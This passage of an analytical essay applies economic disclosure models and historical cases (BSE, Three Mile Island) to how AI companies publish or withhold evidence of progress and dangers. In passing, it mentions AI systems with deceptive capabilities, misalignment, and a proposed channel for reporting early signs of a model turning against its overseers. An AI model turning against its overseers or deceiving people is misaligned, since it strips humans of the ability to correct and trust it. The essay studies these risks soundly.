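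*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from these figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The calculation left out an internal model that was also in the published data.

OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern, and hopes developers will use perplexity to inform common standards.

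OpenAI thus gave up some secrecy and knew that rivals could benefit. This counts against the idea that AI companies always prefer to hide their progress, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI published. A company that sincerely wanted common limits would have reason to release the record, but so would one that hoped to discourage rivals or impress investors, since the record showed rapid improvement. The timing fits both explanations. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI published the record of that flat period only after progress had accelerated. But it also published soon after AI companies had agreed with the White House to develop safety standards, which supports OpenAI's own explanation. Publishing equally detailed figures during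 a slowdown would be stronger evidence that OpenAI wasn't simply advertising its success.

Outsiders can also verify the record only partly, because they can analyze the numbers but can't repeat the test without OpenAI's code and unreleased models. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admitted that its test sample was small. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that developers could game a limit on perplexity, and lists the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the problems Pachocki acknowledges. None of this suggests that OpenAI misstated its figures.

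Accurate figures for pretraining can give an incomplete picture of a company's progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could publish its pretraining loss without disclosing a breakthrough in reinforcement learning.

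Lorica also reports that Anthropic has since shared its own pretraining measurements. In Kocourek's model, a firm never reveals its success after its rival has done so. The model leaves out shared safety standards and public pressure, so Anthropic's decision doesn't refute it. The decision does suggest that such considerations can change what a company discloses. As with OpenAI, the disclosure alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

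### A rumor about mathematics

OpenAI has also given an unusually direct account of how it reacted to news of others' progress. In September 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI says that on September 1 it "heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). It says these rumors and a sudden improvement in its internal model inspired it to try the model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The model reached its solution on September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

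The quoted passage doesn't name a rival. The connection with Anthropic comes from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they made a breakthrough on August 15. According to Willison's summary, the two learned that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved a major problem. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it sent its first prompt only after it had received information about their work.

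Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. He was told the model did not look up user data, but says he got no answer about training. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research.

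By OpenAI's own account, rumors of someone else's success helped prompt it to begin a major effort. That is close to pursuit, although the rumors affected what OpenAI did with its model, not its decision to build it. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the model's training began on August 28, four days before the company heard the rumors.

The episode doesn't show that OpenAI's main aim was to beat Anthropic. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems, and it may have wanted to find out what its new model could do. Willison writes that OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result. Both offers would be odd if OpenAI only wanted to be first. But it also refused to invite Alpöge as a co-author because it competes with his employer, so the rivalry affected some of its decisions.

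In Kocourek's model, a firm with no breakthrough makes less effort when it learns that its rival has one. OpenAI instead worked harder after hearing a rumor that someone had solved a Millennium problem. One likely reason is that the firms in the model already know that the patent is attainable, whereas nobody could be sure that anyone would solve a Millennium problem soon. The rumor made the attempt look more promising, even without details of the method. A company with a capable rival therefore has a reason to hide that it made a breakthrough, as well as how it did so.

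## Why would a company stay silent about a danger it can prove?

A company that discovers a danger in its own model can sometimes prove it, for example by letting outsiders repeat the test. Like the firms in Kocourek's patent race, it can then withhold evidence but not fake it. In 1981 two economists showed that such a company may be unable to hide anything, because a rational audience will treat its silence as bad news.

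### How silence can reveal the truth

Suppose three companies have each measured how dangerous their newest model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and their results are 10, 50 and 90. The public knows the three results but not which company got which. Each company wants its model to look as safe as possible and can publish its result, with proof, at no cost.

If nobody published, the public would rate every model at the average, 50. The company at 10 would get a better rating by publishing, so it does. The two remaining results average 70, so the company at 50 now wants to publish too. That leaves only the company at 90, and everyone can work out its result even if it stays silent. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

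*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty. The argument works even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again, so it doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

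Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman or a regulated firm that chooses which data to show a decision-maker. If the decision-maker can detect that something is missing, its best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the missing data are very unfavorable. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

If this always worked, a law requiring companies to report dangers would add nothing to a law against lying. But the argument holds only if the audience knows the company has evidence, can easily check it, and knows which way the company wants to sway them. The evidence must also be specific. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". An AI company's claim to take safety seriously is closer to the doctor's claim.

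### Why companies can stay silent

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure itself harms the company. Suppose that publishing a result hurts each company as much as 25 extra points of perceived danger would. The company at 10 still publishes. The company at 50 could improve its rating by only 20 points, from 70 to 50, so it stays silent, and so does the company at 90. The public rates both at 70, overestimating the danger from the company at 50 and underestimating the danger from the company at 90. Zhu's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015) summarizes a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia with the same logic, in which a manager releases only news above a certain quality.

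A company may also stay silent because the audience can't tell whether it has any evidence. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye proposed this explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) for why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use. Suppose again that publishing is free, but each company has only a 50% chance of having tested its model. Untested models have an average danger of 50. If companies that find 10 or 50 publish and those that find 90 don't, the silent group contains three untested companies for every one that is hiding a 90. The public therefore rates a silent company at 60. A company at 90 looks 30 points safer by staying silent, while companies at 10 or 50 would look more dangerous, so they publish.

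This picture fits AI companies better than Grossman's, since outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run. It also gives a company a reason not to look for a danger. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists this among earlier explanations for incomplete disclosure. Another is that a company with good news may keep quiet because disclosing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain.

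Jin and colleagues then removed all these complications in a laboratory experiment, and unraveling still failed. A sender saw a number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver, who knew the sender had seen the number, tried to guess it, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, every sender except one with the lowest number should reveal it. The participants played 45 rounds, switching roles at random, but senders kept withholding low numbers and receivers kept guessing too high when they heard nothing.

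After the experimenters showed receivers how often senders had revealed each number, receivers became more skeptical and senders disclosed more. Telling receivers only the average of the revealed numbers made no difference. The public could not easily get the first kind of statistic about AI, because someone would have to know how many dangerous findings companies had withheld.

These explanations can all be true at once. Verrecchia (2001) surveyed the field in *Essays on Disclosure* and found no unifying theory, only separate models that each cover a small part of the problem.

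### What the largest companies report

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied how often large companies publicly acknowledge risks from AI. Their sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to search them for 24 kinds of risk. People then checked every classification.

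Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus 8 points. More than half of the acknowledgements concerned just five risks: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Almost no company mentioned "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or cyber-offense that could enable mass harm. Yet 272 experts in a companion survey judged this risk to be among the most severe. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers didn't intend.

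These figures don't show that the silent companies were hiding evidence. Some may never have assessed the risks, and as Saeri and colleagues point out, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it or disclose a risk without managing it. Outsiders who can't distinguish these cases are like Dye's investors. An acknowledgement is also much weaker than the proof in Grossman's argument, because a company only has to say publicly that a risk exists or is relevant. Even so, most large companies don't seem to expect their audience to punish silence.

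The study provides less evidence about companies at the frontier of AI, because several of them weren't publicly traded and so were left out.

### A warning with two audiences

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses these events to introduce a problem that the unraveling argument leaves out. Defenders needed the warning, but competitors could also learn from it that Anthropic had built a model that could find such flaws.

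Altman made an accusation about motive, while Anthropic said its purpose was defensive. An announcement could serve both purposes, and a company can profit from a warning that is entirely true.

There is no public evidence that the announcement changed OpenAI's research plans. A week later OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the program had been running since February, and giving defenders wider access is different from speeding up research. Anthropic also published benchmark results alongside its warning, so rivals could learn about the model's abilities directly. Ding's model leaves out such results and describes what a rival would infer from proof of a danger alone.

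In Ding's numerical example, company A has a 20% chance of finding proof that its model is dangerous. A may also be *advanced*, meaning it has reached a technical milestone but its rival, B, could still catch up. Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so A is advanced in 70% of the cases where it finds proof and only 10% of the cases where it doesn't.

B can keep to its schedule or speed up, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up adds 10 to B's payoff if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't. It also lowers B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is real, because an accident would hurt B too.

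Before it hears anything from A, B thinks there is a 22% chance that A is advanced. By speeding up, B would gain 2.2 on average and lose 3.6, so it keeps to its schedule. If A proves the danger, the loss rises to 6, and B speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. If A always published its proof, B would put that chance at 70% after seeing it, and would speed up after every warning. The proof makes B more cautious, but it also makes B think A is more likely to be advanced, and the second effect is stronger.

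But A can choose whether to publish. Suppose a warning brings A a return of 4, before costs. Part of this return comes from the defenders' work, which makes an accident less likely, and the rest is a reward such as publicity or a subsidy. Preparing the warning involves work such as having outsiders check the evidence and removing details that attackers could use. This costs A anything from 0 to 12, with every amount equally likely. If B responds by speeding up, A loses 1 if it isn't advanced and 3 if it is, because an advanced A also has a lead to protect.

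If B never responded, A would warn whenever the preparation cost was below 4, whether or not A was advanced. But then 70% of warnings would come from advanced companies, so B would want to respond every time. If B always responded, advanced companies would warn only when the cost was below 1, and others only when it was below 3. Advanced companies would send only 44% of warnings, so B would not want to respond.

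In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. Among companies with proof, 18% of the advanced ones warn, compared with 28% of the others. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced companies, so B is willing to speed up after some warnings but not all.

Suppose preparing a warning reduces a company's payoff by 3. If the company isn't advanced, it still expects a net gain of about 0.4 from warning, so it speaks. If it is advanced, it expects a net loss of about 0.8, so it stays silent even though it has the same evidence.

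This silence misleads anyone who relies on A's announcements. A listener who knows how often companies warn, and hears nothing from A, lowers their estimate of the chance that A has found a danger from 20% to about 16%. A warning would have raised it to 100%. By Sobel's definition, A deceives the listener when it withholds its proof.

In this example, most of the silent companies say nothing because a warning would cost too much to prepare. Two thirds of the companies with proof would stay silent for that reason even if B never responded, and fear of pursuit raises the silent share to 79%. Cheaper ways to verify and publish evidence might therefore lead many companies to give warnings, although they could also change how B responds.

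The result depends on B's belief that it can still catch up. If A's lead were too large, news of its progress would discourage B, and an advanced company would have an extra reason to warn. The result also depends on how much B fears an accident. If a confirmed danger added 5 to B's costs instead of 3, B would speed up only if it thought there was at least an 80% chance that A was advanced, so warnings would no longer provoke pursuit.

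*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about fear slowing the race, even after a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people often expect to make competitors more cautious. In its model the winner takes nearly everything, so companies that raise their estimates of the danger still feel almost the same pressure to be first. A disaster can even speed up the race, depending on how each company compares its own prospects with its rival's. It slows the race only if it leads to something, such as new liability rules, that changes what the companies stand to gain or lose.

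### When rewards make warnings riskier

Companies withhold so many warnings that it might seem wise to reward those that issue them. In Ding's example, a warning makes an accident 3 percentage points less likely because defenders act on it, but pursuit makes an accident 4 points more likely. Warnings therefore reduce the overall risk if fewer than 75% of them lead to pursuit.

A would lose 25 in an accident, so the defenders' work is worth 0.75 to A. Anything above that is an outside reward. The table follows from Ding's formulas, and its first two rows cover only companies that have proof.

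| Return to A from a warning | 0.75 (no reward) | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that warn | 3% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| Other companies that warn | 5% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings that lead to pursuit | 11% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

A modest reward makes everyone safer by drawing out more warnings. Above a return of 2.475, the extra pursuit starts to undo this benefit. Above 4.95, everyone would be safer if nobody could warn at all, in which case the chance of an accident in this example would be 3.6%. The changes in risk are small because few projects both find a danger and publish it.

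As returns rise from 0.75 to 4, the share of warnings that come from advanced companies stays at 60%. A higher reward would tempt more advanced companies to speak, but B responds more often, which deters just enough of them to keep the share constant. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of companies would miss the increase in pursuit. The share stays exactly constant only if every rival has the same threshold. If some rivals can speed up more easily than others, it rises a little as rewards grow.

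Without outside rewards, a voluntary warning always lowers the expected risk in Ding's model. A would suffer from the same accident as everyone else, and it also has to pay to prepare the warning and may lose part of its lead, so it would warn only if the defenders' work reduced the risk by more than pursuit increased it. This may not hold if a warning mainly protects A's own customers while B's faster research endangers other people.

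Ding counts publicity as an outside reward, so Altman's accusation has some practical importance. If Anthropic expected to gain commercially from the Mythos announcement, its willingness to warn doesn't by itself show that the warning made the world safer, but the gain wouldn't show that the warning did harm either. At a return of 4, warnings still reduce the risk even though more than three quarters of what the company gets is outside reward.

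When the return is 1 or less, as it is with no reward, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Companies stay silent because they expect B to assume that any warning comes from an advanced company and to speed up in response. Ding argues that B should assume the opposite, since companies that aren't advanced lose less from pursuit and so have more reason to break the silence. This inference is reasonable, but it is a subtle one for companies to rely on B making when no one has yet issued a warning.

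### Warning defenders in private

A company could avoid the problem by telling defenders without telling its rivals. In Ding's model, at a return of 4, a third of companies with proof would use a private channel if it never leaked, reached as many defenders as public disclosure would, and brought the same reward. None of these reports would lead to pursuit by rivals.

Realistically, a private report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning. Suppose it makes an accident 2 points less likely instead of 3, and earns the same outside reward. Its return to A is then 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced company will accept this loss of 0.25 if it expects to lose more than that from pursuit after a public warning. Since pursuit lowers its payoff by 3, it switches to the private channel once more than 8.3% of public warnings lead to pursuit.

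If B responded more often than that, every advanced company would report privately, and B would have no reason to pursue the public warnings that remained. If B responded less often, no one would use the private channel, so advanced companies would send more than 60% of public warnings and B would want to respond to all of them. Pursuit therefore settles at 8.3%, down from 61%.

Reporting also rises, because companies have less to fear. About 31% of advanced companies with proof now report, two thirds of them publicly. Among the others, 33% report, all publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from public warnings that previously were withheld or provoked pursuit.

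All this assumes that a private report brings the same reward as a public warning. If the reward were publicity, a private report would earn none and would be worth only 0.5 to A, compared with 4 for a public warning. No company would then choose the private channel over a public warning, and pursuit would stay at 61%. A confidential channel is therefore more likely to help if a regulator or another outside body rewards companies for using it.

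*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes something similar as part of an early-warning system that borrows from bank regulation. Through one of the system's channels, an independent working group would receive early signs that a model was turning against its overseers. The group would have to keep its reports from reaching competitors and have enough access to defenders to act on what it learned.

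If A had to publish every proof it found, B would know each time that there was a 70% chance A was advanced, and would speed up. With Ding's numbers, this would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, although a law that also restrained B could change the result.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

In Ding's model, B never doubts the danger, because A can't fake or exaggerate its proof. Evidence about AI is often less clear, and a rival may suspect that a company is exaggerating a danger to slow everyone else down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, which the machine-learning conference ICML published in 2026, studies this suspicion. In its model, two AI companies each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

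One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which each company waits for too high a level of risk before acting because it is afraid of losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. This gives a company another reason to stay silent, since there is little point in sharing a warning that its rival won't act on.

The other result is that a company can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look worse. This can happen even when every result is genuine, as a simple example separate from the paper's own model shows. Suppose a test raises an alarm in 60% of dangerous AI models and 20% of safe ones, and a rival thinks the company's AI model has a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the company runs the test once and always reports the result, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 50%.

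Now suppose the rival believes that the company runs ten independent tests and shows only an alarming one. At least one test would almost certainly raise an alarm if the model were dangerous, but this would also happen 89% of the time if the model were safe. The same alarm then raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 25% to 27%. This suspicion also hurts a company that really did run only one test, unless it can prove that it left nothing out.

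The rival could solve the problem by acting like Milgrom's skeptical decision-maker and assuming that any missing results were reassuring, which would push the company to publish all ten. But the rival first has to know how many tests there were and which way the company is trying to sway it. The direction here is the reverse of the one in the unraveling example, where each company wanted its model to look safe.

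Altman's phrase could express either kind of response. Ding takes it as a sign that competitors can see a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance. But someone who calls a warning "fear-based marketing" may mean that it exaggerates the danger. A rival that believes the danger is exaggerated has less reason to slow down, and if it also believes the progress is real, it has more reason to hurry. Neither model includes a rival with both beliefs, which would make warnings more dangerous than Ding's figures indicate.

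According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. That rival will often have a model almost as capable as the company's. Such a rival is also likely to think it can still catch up, so a company may be least willing to warn the competitor most able to confirm the danger.

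## Does hiding a danger keep the public calm, and is the calm worth having?

A company may also stay silent about a danger because it fears how the public will react. Frightened people might hoard supplies, flee, or demand rules that do more harm than the danger. If so, a calming half-truth could leave them better off than the full truth would.

In June 2020, Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official during the COVID-19 pandemic, was asked why Americans weren't told to wear masks at first. He said that masks were in very short supply and that officials wanted healthcare workers to have them. *Disclosure in Epidemics* (Hu and Zhou, 2020) quotes this answer and shows that vagueness can help the public even when everyone behaves sensibly.

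In the model, people know how likely they are to be infected, but only the authorities know how severe the disease is. Suppose hospitals can treat half the population, and people's chances of infection are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An untreated infection does between 0 and 100 units of harm, and going to the hospital is as bad as 20 units of harm. If people believe an untreated infection does 40 units of harm, the trip is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 50% chance of infection, so half the population goes and the hospitals are exactly full.

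Now suppose the harm is really 60 and people know it. Then 60% of them go to the hospitals, which turn away one visitor in six. Some people who are probably healthy take places from people who are probably ill. The average person loses 21, counting both the trips and the untreated infections. If everyone had believed the harm was 40, the average loss would have been 17.5.

But a reasonable public won't believe the harm is 40 just because the authorities say so. The authorities have to give the same vague message in some milder cases too, so that the harm averages 40 across all the cases in which people hear it. As a result, people go to the hospital too readily when the disease is mild. If every level of harm from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best policy in this example is to give one message for any harm between about 15 and 65, and the exact figure otherwise.

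Full transparency is never the best policy in Hu and Zhou's model, but the authorities tell the truth about the worst diseases. As a disease gets worse, the losses from crowding grow only up to a point, and hiding a graver disease would mean hiding more of the mild ones too. The model assumes that the authorities want what is best for the public and stick to an announced policy. An AI company that was vague about a moderate danger would have to show that it met both conditions, and the model doesn't justify hiding an extreme danger.

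The argument about harmful rules depends even more on the company's judgment. Suppose the public would impose strict rules if it thought the chance of danger was above 50%, but the rules do more good than harm only above 80%. If the actual chance were 60%, a company that kept people calm would benefit them. But it would have to be right about both the danger and the harm from the rules, some of which would fall on the company itself.

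### Calming people who know they are being calmed

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can sway a rational audience that knows their aim. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to run, even while honestly reporting every result.

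The same method can keep the public calm. Suppose people think there is a 60% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and they are calm only if they put that chance at 50% or below. The company wants them to be calm whether or not the model is dangerous. If it says nothing, they are alarmed. If it always tells the truth, they are calm 40% of the time.

The company can do better by binding itself to a rule before it learns the facts. It will say "safe" whenever the model is safe, and also in two thirds of the cases where the model is dangerous. Safe models make up 40% of all cases, and dangerous ones that the company calls safe make up another 40%. When people hear "safe", they therefore put the chance of danger at

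0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5,

which is just low enough to keep them calm. They are calm 80% of the time, and for half of that time the danger is real. In the remaining 20% of cases the company says "dangerous", and they know that it is.

Their beliefs are still right on average, since 80% of 50 plus 20% of 100 is 60. Bayes's rule requires the average to match the starting belief, but the company can choose how beliefs vary around that average. It leaves people exactly at their threshold when they are calm and certain of the danger when they aren't. If people start with a probability *p* above one half, the company can keep them calm at most 2(1 − *p*) of the time, which falls from 80% when *p* is 60% to 20% when *p* is 90%.

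The public gains nothing from this calm if needless alarm and misplaced calm are equally bad, as wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are for Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. With no information, people are always alarmed, and they are right 60% of the time. If the company told the truth, they would always be right. Under the company's rule, they are rightly calm 40% of the time and rightly alarmed 20% of the time, so they are still right only 60% of the time.

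Without commitment, the company loses the calm too. It would call every model "safe", so people would ignore the word, as company B ignored A's announcement in the race. They would still put the danger at 60% and stay alarmed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game, including those of Crawford and Sobel, Grossman, Milgrom and Kartik. So with these numbers, no way of communicating could keep a rational public calm more than 80% of the time.

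A company could get the commitment it needs by choosing a weak test. Suppose it publicly adopts a test that never flags a safe model and flags only a third of dangerous ones. If it reports every result honestly, people are calm 80% of the time. The company doesn't need to promise to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if it can hide results but not fake them, provided the audience knows which test it ran. As in Grossman's argument, the audience then infers from silence that the model failed.

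When a dangerous model passes such a test, the public lowers its estimate of the danger from 60% to 50%, which is further from the truth, although nobody has lied. Medical journals make researchers register a trial's design before they enroll patients, which stops them from changing it later. Registration would likewise hold an AI company to its announced test, but it wouldn't make a weak test stronger, so outsiders also need to know how often the test would miss a real danger.

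Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies official reports that are sometimes genuine and sometimes dictated by a leader, and the audience can't tell which. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an independent team writes the company's safety report, and otherwise executives dictate the word "safe". The company can still keep people calm 80% of the time, but only if the team misses no more than a third of dangers, instead of the two thirds it could miss under full commitment. If the team's chance of writing the report is one third, it must report every danger. If the chance is any lower, people are never calm, because the word "safe" is too likely to have come from the executives.

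### Warnings and reputation

An organization that issues repeated warnings must also consider whether people will believe the next one. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang's *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (2020) models a public agency that receives early information about a series of threats. The agency's reputation is how accurate its audience believes that information to be. The agency tells everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate. When its reputation is low, it plays down threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. When its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates them, and does so more as its reputation declines.

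The example of the World Health Organization (WHO) prompted this work. Alizamir and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19*, point out that the WHO's credibility may be its only means of getting governments to act. Critics accused it of exaggerating the H1N1 flu in 2009, when it declared an emergency over a relatively mild outbreak, and of playing down Ebola in West Africa in 2014, when it declared one too late. The model suggests that concern for reputation could produce both kinds of error, but doesn't establish that it did. Alizamir and colleagues also mention suspicions that the WHO was protecting the drug industry in the first case and European economic interests in the second.

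AI companies face a similar series of decisions, since they may have to describe the dangers of each new model. A company whose warnings people distrust might therefore play down a danger to help its future credibility, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from an attempt to protect sales.

Whether a government has reason to hide a danger also depends on its priorities. *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* (de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang, 2021) models a government that wants people to comply with confinement measures. The government has a reason to play down the disease if it cares much more about the economy than about health, and to exaggerate it if its priorities are the reverse. If it gives the two similar enough weight, it should always be fully transparent. It plays down the disease more when the economic damage falls more unevenly. If an AI company would be hurt most by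 public alarm and little by an accident, it resembles the government that puts the economy first, and its wish to reassure people is weak evidence that they need reassurance.

### Do frightened people panic?

Sociologists who study disasters have found little of the panic that officials fear. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) reviews nearly 50 years of evidence and concludes that people in danger rarely act recklessly or harm others to save themselves. American researchers who studied the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything that could be called panic.

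One of Clarke's examples is a 1977 supper club fire in Kentucky that killed 165 people. When staff told customers to leave, most lined up calmly at the exits. Once smoke and flames entered the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they didn't attack one another to get out. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

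This evidence has limits. Clarke acknowledges that nobody has made a full survey of disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is. Clarke's later paper, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003), says only that it is rare "at least in the United States". Most of the cases also involve people who could see the danger and help those next to them, so they are weaker evidence of how voters or investors would respond to news that an AI system might cause a catastrophe in a few years.

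The research doesn't answer Hu and Zhou either, because the hospital visitors in their model don't panic. Each makes a reasonable choice that leaves others worse off, much like a depositor who withdraws money because other depositors are about to do the same. But an authority can prevent such a rush without hiding bad news. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, model people who must decide when to abandon something, such as a bank, and who may bring it down by leaving even though it is sound. If an authority promptly warns of any impending disaster, the only reasonable strategy is to wait for the warning and follow it, and the panic disappears. People can stay calm when there is no warning because they trust the authority to warn them of any danger, which they couldn't do if it hid dangers.

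Leaders' fear of panic can itself be a problem. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) uses examples such as the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States to suggest that people in power may fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", but it raises the possibility that officials who withhold information are misjudging the public.

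### The British government and mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Britain confirmed its first cases in December 1986, and officials soon considered whether people could catch it. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a senior agriculture ministry official told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of this, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The government took precautions to protect people and repeatedly told them that beef was safe to eat.

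On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. Ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. By the time a public inquiry chaired by Lord Phillips reported in 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The inquiry found that the government believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, but it still calls the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* quotes a harsher line from the full report, which describes an approach "whose object was sedation".

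Much of the trouble came from what the reassurances left out. Officials thought beef was safe as long as farmers and slaughterhouses followed the precautions, but some statements didn't mention this condition. The BSE Inquiry found that the public therefore heard two messages, that beef was safe and that people couldn't catch BSE. The government didn't hide the growing scientific knowledge about the disease, but it never told people that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. By Sobel's definition, officials deceived the public without lying, because mentioning the condition and the uncertainty would have left people closer to the truth.

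The silence also weakened the precautions against BSE. The government didn't tell the people who had to carry out and enforce them that the disease might threaten human life. According to the inquiry, the widespread belief that BSE posed no such threat affected how rigorously they applied the precautions. Reassurance could therefore make beef less safe. A company that assures everyone its AI model is harmless runs a similar risk if its own engineers, or the customers who install its safeguards, believe it.

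We can't know how the public would have reacted if officials had been frank. Beef sales might have collapsed in 1988 over a risk that officials sincerely thought was remote. The inquiry also found that most of those responsible for the response deserved credit, and that the agriculture ministry did not have a policy of favoring farmers over consumers. But officials could have said something between "beef is safe" and an alarm. The official's sentence of 1988 would have been accurate, and they could have added what the government was doing about the risk.

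Scientific advisers faced the same choice, and the inquiry found that they repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid alarming the public. The Independent quotes its recommendation that advisory committees should not do this. *BSE in the UK* finds that officials did not address the uncertainty at all in their public statements, apparently because they feared the public would overreact. When the link between BSE and human disease became public, people felt betrayed, and the government lost both its credibility and the calm it had tried to preserve.

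During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, representatives of the company that ran the plant were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern", Clarke recounts. They failed to tell the public, and also some government officials, how serious the situation was. The officials needed the facts to decide how to protect people, and calming them did not reduce the danger.

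### Announcing a danger without the details

A company can have a good reason to withhold facts even if it isn't worried about panic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He says the hazard can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, or from the general idea that something is possible.

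In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers, and said that the US standards for it don't share the weaknesses.

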